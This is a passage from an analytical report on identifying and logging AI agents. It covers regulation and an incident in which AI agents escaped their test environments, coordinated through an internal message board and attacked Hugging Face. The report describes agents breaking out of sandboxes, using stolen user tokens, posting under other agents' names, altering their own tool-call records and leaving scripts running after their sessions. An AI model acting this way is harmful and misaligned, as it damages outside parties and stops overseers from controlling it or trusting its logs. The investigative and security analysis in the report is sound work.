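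Counts of machine identities have a similar problem. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) gives a figure of more than 80 for every human identity in one place and up to 144 in another. These counts include service accounts, API tokens and automated scripts as well as AI agents, and they depend on how finely a company assigns identities. A company with 1,000 employees and 80 machine identities for each would have 80,000. If it ran the support fleet and registered every session as a separate identity, it would add 200,000 in a day and its ratio would rise to 280, without any more agents.

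### What official guidance requires

In 2026 the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), began a project on identity and authorization for software and AI agents. Kurtz and Krawiecka take this as a sign that authoritative US standards will follow. The project's concept paper proposes work and invites comments, but does not require operators to identify sessions or deployments.

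The EU's AI Act requires AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, but only for uses that it classes as high-risk. An agent that screens job applicants would generally be high-risk, and the airline's refund agent probably wouldn't. The records must help people recognise when the system poses a risk, follow its performance once it is on the market, and monitor its operation.

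The law applies these duties to the "AI system" and doesn't say whether a log entry must identify a deployment, a session or an instance. An operator could argue that a deployment name is enough, but a finer identifier would serve the log's purposes better, because an operator running 21 conversations at once under one name would struggle to show which of them had rejected an applicant unfairly. The Act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who checked the result. This amounts to a record for each session, although the law doesn't require a session number.

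Companies that supply or use high-risk systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months. A table of the support fleet's sessions would grow to about 5.5 gigabytes in that time, which is easy to store. With temporary directory identities, the operator would also have to keep its own record of what each ID referred to, because Microsoft permanently removes deleted objects long before six months have passed.

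In April, Kurtz and Krawiecka expected the main duties for high-risk systems to take effect on August 2, 2026. The EU has since postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

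## Incidents in which investigators had to tell agents apart

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing repeatedly got around the controls on their environments. In July some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An OpenAI technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) try to establish which agents did what.

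The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of them in parallel, each a separate instance with its own task, and intended to keep them isolated from each other. But about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another in Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

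Neither account is fully independent. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. They took no payment, but they used free computing credits, worked from data that OpenAI supplied, and let OpenAI redact non-public information. METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

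### Hours to find the test, weeks to find the agents

On July 19 at 12:03 UTC, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity by internal roles associated with Artifactory, a package store. The alert identified those roles but not the agent behind the activity. By 17:37, responders had begun to stop the active ExploitGym runs.

Responders found the link to Hugging Face a day later, on July 20, when they discovered Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an account with an outside company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in to its own systems. It had also found the same outside account and the hostname of OpenAI's package store in its investigation.

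Tracing actions to individual agents took much longer. In early August METR could trace only a minority of the messages about the attack to the agents that wrote them. It could trace nearly all messages only after its last visit, on August 15 and 16, four weeks after the alert. OpenAI's own staff may have traced some messages sooner, since METR didn't start until July 29.

Faster attribution might not have prevented the attack. On June 27, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation that was using Artifactory as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. An internal team had seen an agent using such a board a month before that. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. But the responders already knew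 which evaluation was responsible, and identifying each agent wouldn't obviously have changed their advice.

### Tracing a message to its author

Before July, many research workloads used the same credential for Artifactory, so a record of its use could show that some workload had written a message, but not which one. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads on July 5 and 6, after agents had taken control of Artifactory. That fixed a security problem, but it doesn't seem to have given each run a name that Artifactory could check. An agent later reasoned that the board was "unauthenticated" and that "names can be posted by anyone".

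The best record of each agent was its transcript, which contained its reasoning and actions. OpenAI kept a separate transcript for each run, so a transcript identified one instance. The messages did not refer to transcripts, so investigators had to search to match messages to transcripts.

The choice of transcripts limited METR's first attempt to trace messages to agents. OpenAI initially supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR took 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack and identified the agents that wrote three of them. OpenAI searched the same transcripts more thoroughly and identified the agents for six. It then repeated the search with about 300 such messages and traced a quarter of them. Most of the activity came from agents whose transcripts weren't in the set.

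For METR's last visit, OpenAI searched for every ExploitGym transcript from July 7 to 13 that mentioned the part of Artifactory where the main board was. The search found 1,196 transcripts, which, with the earlier set, gave METR about 1,300. METR then drew 100 messages at random and had an AI model search for the point where an agent wrote each one.

| Result of the search | Messages out of 100 |
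| --- | --- |
| Found the agent and the action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the likely agent, but its transcript ended before the message | 3 |
| Found the agent, but a reset had erased that part of its transcript | 2 |
| Found the likely agent, but not the action | 1 |
| Found the agent whose script probably sent the message, but not when | 1 |
| Found no agent | 1 |

The rows add up to 101, and METR's text reports 93 exact matches and six other matches to an agent, so one of the smaller rows is probably off by one. METR concludes that the agents in its set wrote well over 95% of the messages. This is plausible but slightly stronger than the sample alone supports, because if 99 of 100 sampled messages have a known author, the true share could be between about 94.5% and 99.8%.

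This is a good result for records that nobody designed to fit together. But a model had to search exhaustively through very long transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). METR estimates that its whole investigation, including the tracing, used about $400,000 of computing credits. If the store had recorded a run number with each message, a lookup would have answered the same question.

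The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. METR estimated them by interpolating between moments when an agent happened to see the time, for example in a reply from a web server. When METR tested this method on known times, the median error was about 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. Accurate times helped METR put events in order, but they couldn't have identified an author, because so many agents were running at any given second.

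### Names that the agents chose

Agents on the board signed their messages with names they made up, usually based on their task. The agent that started the main board called itself PHASEONE10841. METR first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned that it was a name only on its third visit.

OpenAI had given some tasks to several agents, so similar names were common. A second agent with the same task as the first also called itself PHASEONE, with a different ending, and took over the first agent's work. Three others used the number 23619 in their names, followed by B, E or F. METR was initially unsure whether each name referred to one agent throughout. Once it had the larger set of transcripts, it found that names usually did, with a few cases of mistaken identity.

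An investigator who had the board but no transcripts would therefore have done fairly well by trusting the names, but wouldn't have known they were reliable. They were reliable partly because the agents were trying to cooperate. An agent trying to shift blame could have posted under another agent's name.

On the morning of July 13, an agent admitted that it had posted under another agent's name and set off an action nobody wanted. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically. Each published a public key beside its name so others could check its later messages against the key. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages, less than 1% of the readable messages on the board that week.

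METR notes that the scheme's only root of trust was the first claim to a name. It had no outside issuer like the one in McGuinness's design, so a signature didn't show which run held the key. METR also found an agent that seemed to act on a signed message without checking the signature.

### Where one run isn't one history

Some of the gaps in METR's sample would have remained even if every run had used a verified identifier.

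An agent's environment sometimes reset, returning the agent and its memory to an earlier state, but the messages it had written since then stayed on the board. One agent reasoned about messages that it had evidently written but didn't remember sending. Chan and colleagues' branching rule would give the agent a new identifier after each reset. If the agent kept a single run number, an investigator would find the right agent but no record of why it wrote the message. METR estimates that resets erased 3 to 4% of the agents' activity after they found the board.

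Agents also left scripts behind. One sampled message came from a background program about three and a half hours after the transcript ended, although METR thinks the agent itself may still have been running. Other agents set up programs to report back to the board after they had submitted their answers and stopped. An investigator who considered only the agents running at the time of such a message would miss the one responsible.

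A transcript can also be wrong about what an agent did. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contain tool calls in which the command on record differs from the one that ran. METR found only small, obvious tests of this trick but couldn't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but METR says agents altered outputs in the transcripts it examined. The two may be describing different logs, or OpenAI may mean that no agent rewrote an existing entry. Either way, an instance identifier on a log entry is only as useful as the entry, so an operator would want a second record that the agent can't reach.

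Finally, the agent that took an action wasn't always the one that had the idea. The second PHASEONE agent sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR sampled, nine had received work that originated with it. The nested `act` field in McGuinness's tokens wouldn't have recorded this, because the agents were peers and an agent didn't receive a token from the peer whose suggestion it followed. METR could reconstruct these connections only because the transcripts recorded what each agent had read as well as what it had written.

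### Counting the agents

The figure of 700 participants depends on a judgment about what counts as taking part. METR had the model GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript and mark agents that attacked Hugging Face or did something clearly instrumental to the attack, such as searching the internet for exposed Hugging Face credentials. Some of the 700 may therefore never have reached Hugging Face's servers, and others may have joined only briefly.

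GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models behind the attack, though it accounted for only about 5% of the agents involved. METR says it didn't notice the model lying in its analysis, but isn't confident that it would have noticed. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing.

The published accounts share no identifier for the agents. OpenAI's report refers to "an agent" or "a separate agent", while METR uses the names from the board. A reader who wants to combine the accounts has to match events by time. OpenAI reports that an agent shared exposed Hugging Face credentials at 09:41 on July 10, and METR reports that an agent called 38148c did so at around 9:40. These are almost certainly the same agent, though OpenAI counts 14 credentials and METR mentions two that worked.

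The two reports are harder to match on the break-in as a whole. OpenAI attributes the main chain of events to "an instance" of its research model, while METR attributes an early step to 38148c and a decisive later one to another agent, JAN183411. OpenAI may have been using "instance" loosely, but run numbers in both reports would have shown which agent or agents it meant.

### What Hugging Face could tell

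Hugging Face had a much coarser view. Its *Security incident disclosure*, published on July 16, 2026, attributes the intrusion to "an autonomous AI agent system". The company hadn't yet determined which language model powered the agents, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. In a later reconstruction, quoted in skybrian's link-blog post *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company recovered about 17,600 actions, largely from logs on a code sandbox, and sorted them into about 6,280 clusters. By then it knew that the models were OpenAI's, but it still described the attacker as one autonomous agent.

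Hugging Face's own access records probably couldn't have separated the agents. The agents had used access tokens belonging to Hugging Face's users, so a log entry would have pointed to the token's owner, who had nothing to do with the attack. The agents also shared these tokens on the board, so two requests with the same token could have come from different agents.

There was some evidence of who operated the agents. METR reports that on July 10 Hugging Face turned some of them away as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server. If Hugging Face kept a record of those refusals, then a day before the break-in it had a sign of where the agents were running. But many harmless programs may also send requests from OpenAI's servers, and agents later went through other companies' systems, which hid their origin.

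With an instance identifier in each request, Hugging Face would have known that it was dealing with hundreds of agents, which might have helped it interpret their activity. For example, at around 01:30 on July 12 a large share of the agents stopped at once, for reasons METR couldn't determine. From outside, the drop in activity could have looked like an attacker finishing or changing plans.

To stop the attack, though, Hugging Face needed to know whom to contact. OpenAI's name would have been enough, because OpenAI operated all the agents. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected its data. Neither company yet knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. If the hostile requests had contained a verified operator identifier, the companies could have found this out at least three days sooner.

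That condition would have been hard to meet. The agents were using other people's tokens and had no reason to present credentials of their own. OpenAI could have added an identifier at the edge of its network, outside the agents' control, but the agents had found ways around that edge. Chan and colleagues' proposal to slow down agents without an ID wouldn't have caught them easily either, since their tokens made them look like ordinary users.

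### What OpenAI had to shut off

OpenAI's containment measures were nearly all much broader than a single agent.

| Date | What OpenAI stopped or removed | Who or what it affected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 5 | The compromised Artifactory deployment and the agents' credentials for it | Every workload that used the store |
| July 19–20 | Active ExploitGym runs, then all new ones | Every agent taking the test |
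| July 20 | Six pods, 22 administrator accounts and 311 repositories | Things that agents had created or used as message boards |
| July 20 | Outbound network access and Artifactory | Research workloads in the same container system |
| By July 23 | All workloads with the research model's family | Every agent running on those models |
| July 25 | Training and inference related to the research model, and for models derived from it | Further research on those models |

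On July 29 OpenAI also found and shut down one more version of the research model that was still in light use.

If OpenAI had been able to stop agents one by one on July 19, that would have done little about the Hugging Face attack, because Hugging Face had already cut off the remaining agents on July 13 and most of the important ones had stopped the day before. Some of the trouble on July 19 came from agents running on a different model. They found key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and withdrawing the earlier agents' identifiers wouldn't have removed that material.

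Stopping agents individually might have been more useful on July 8, when the second message board had a few dozen participants, but it probably would not have contained the fault, because the agents shared it. New agents kept finding the board, and more than 90% of those that had been on it for at least four hours before the attack joined in.

The disruption caused by the wider shutdown is hard to judge. OpenAI says that the incident had no impact on its products' availability, so the burden fell on research. Shutting down would have been a harder choice for an operator whose customers depended on the same agents, because most of the tens of thousands of agents in the July experiments never appeared on the main board. There is no comparable incident in which every agent had its own credential, so we can't directly measure how much sooner such credentials would have ended the attack or how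 much work they would have spared.

OpenAI favours coarse controls and is developing tools to halt evaluations by workload type, agent type or test. It is also expanding automated monitoring of individual agents' reasoning, and staff who receive the most severe alerts can end the experiments involved. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.
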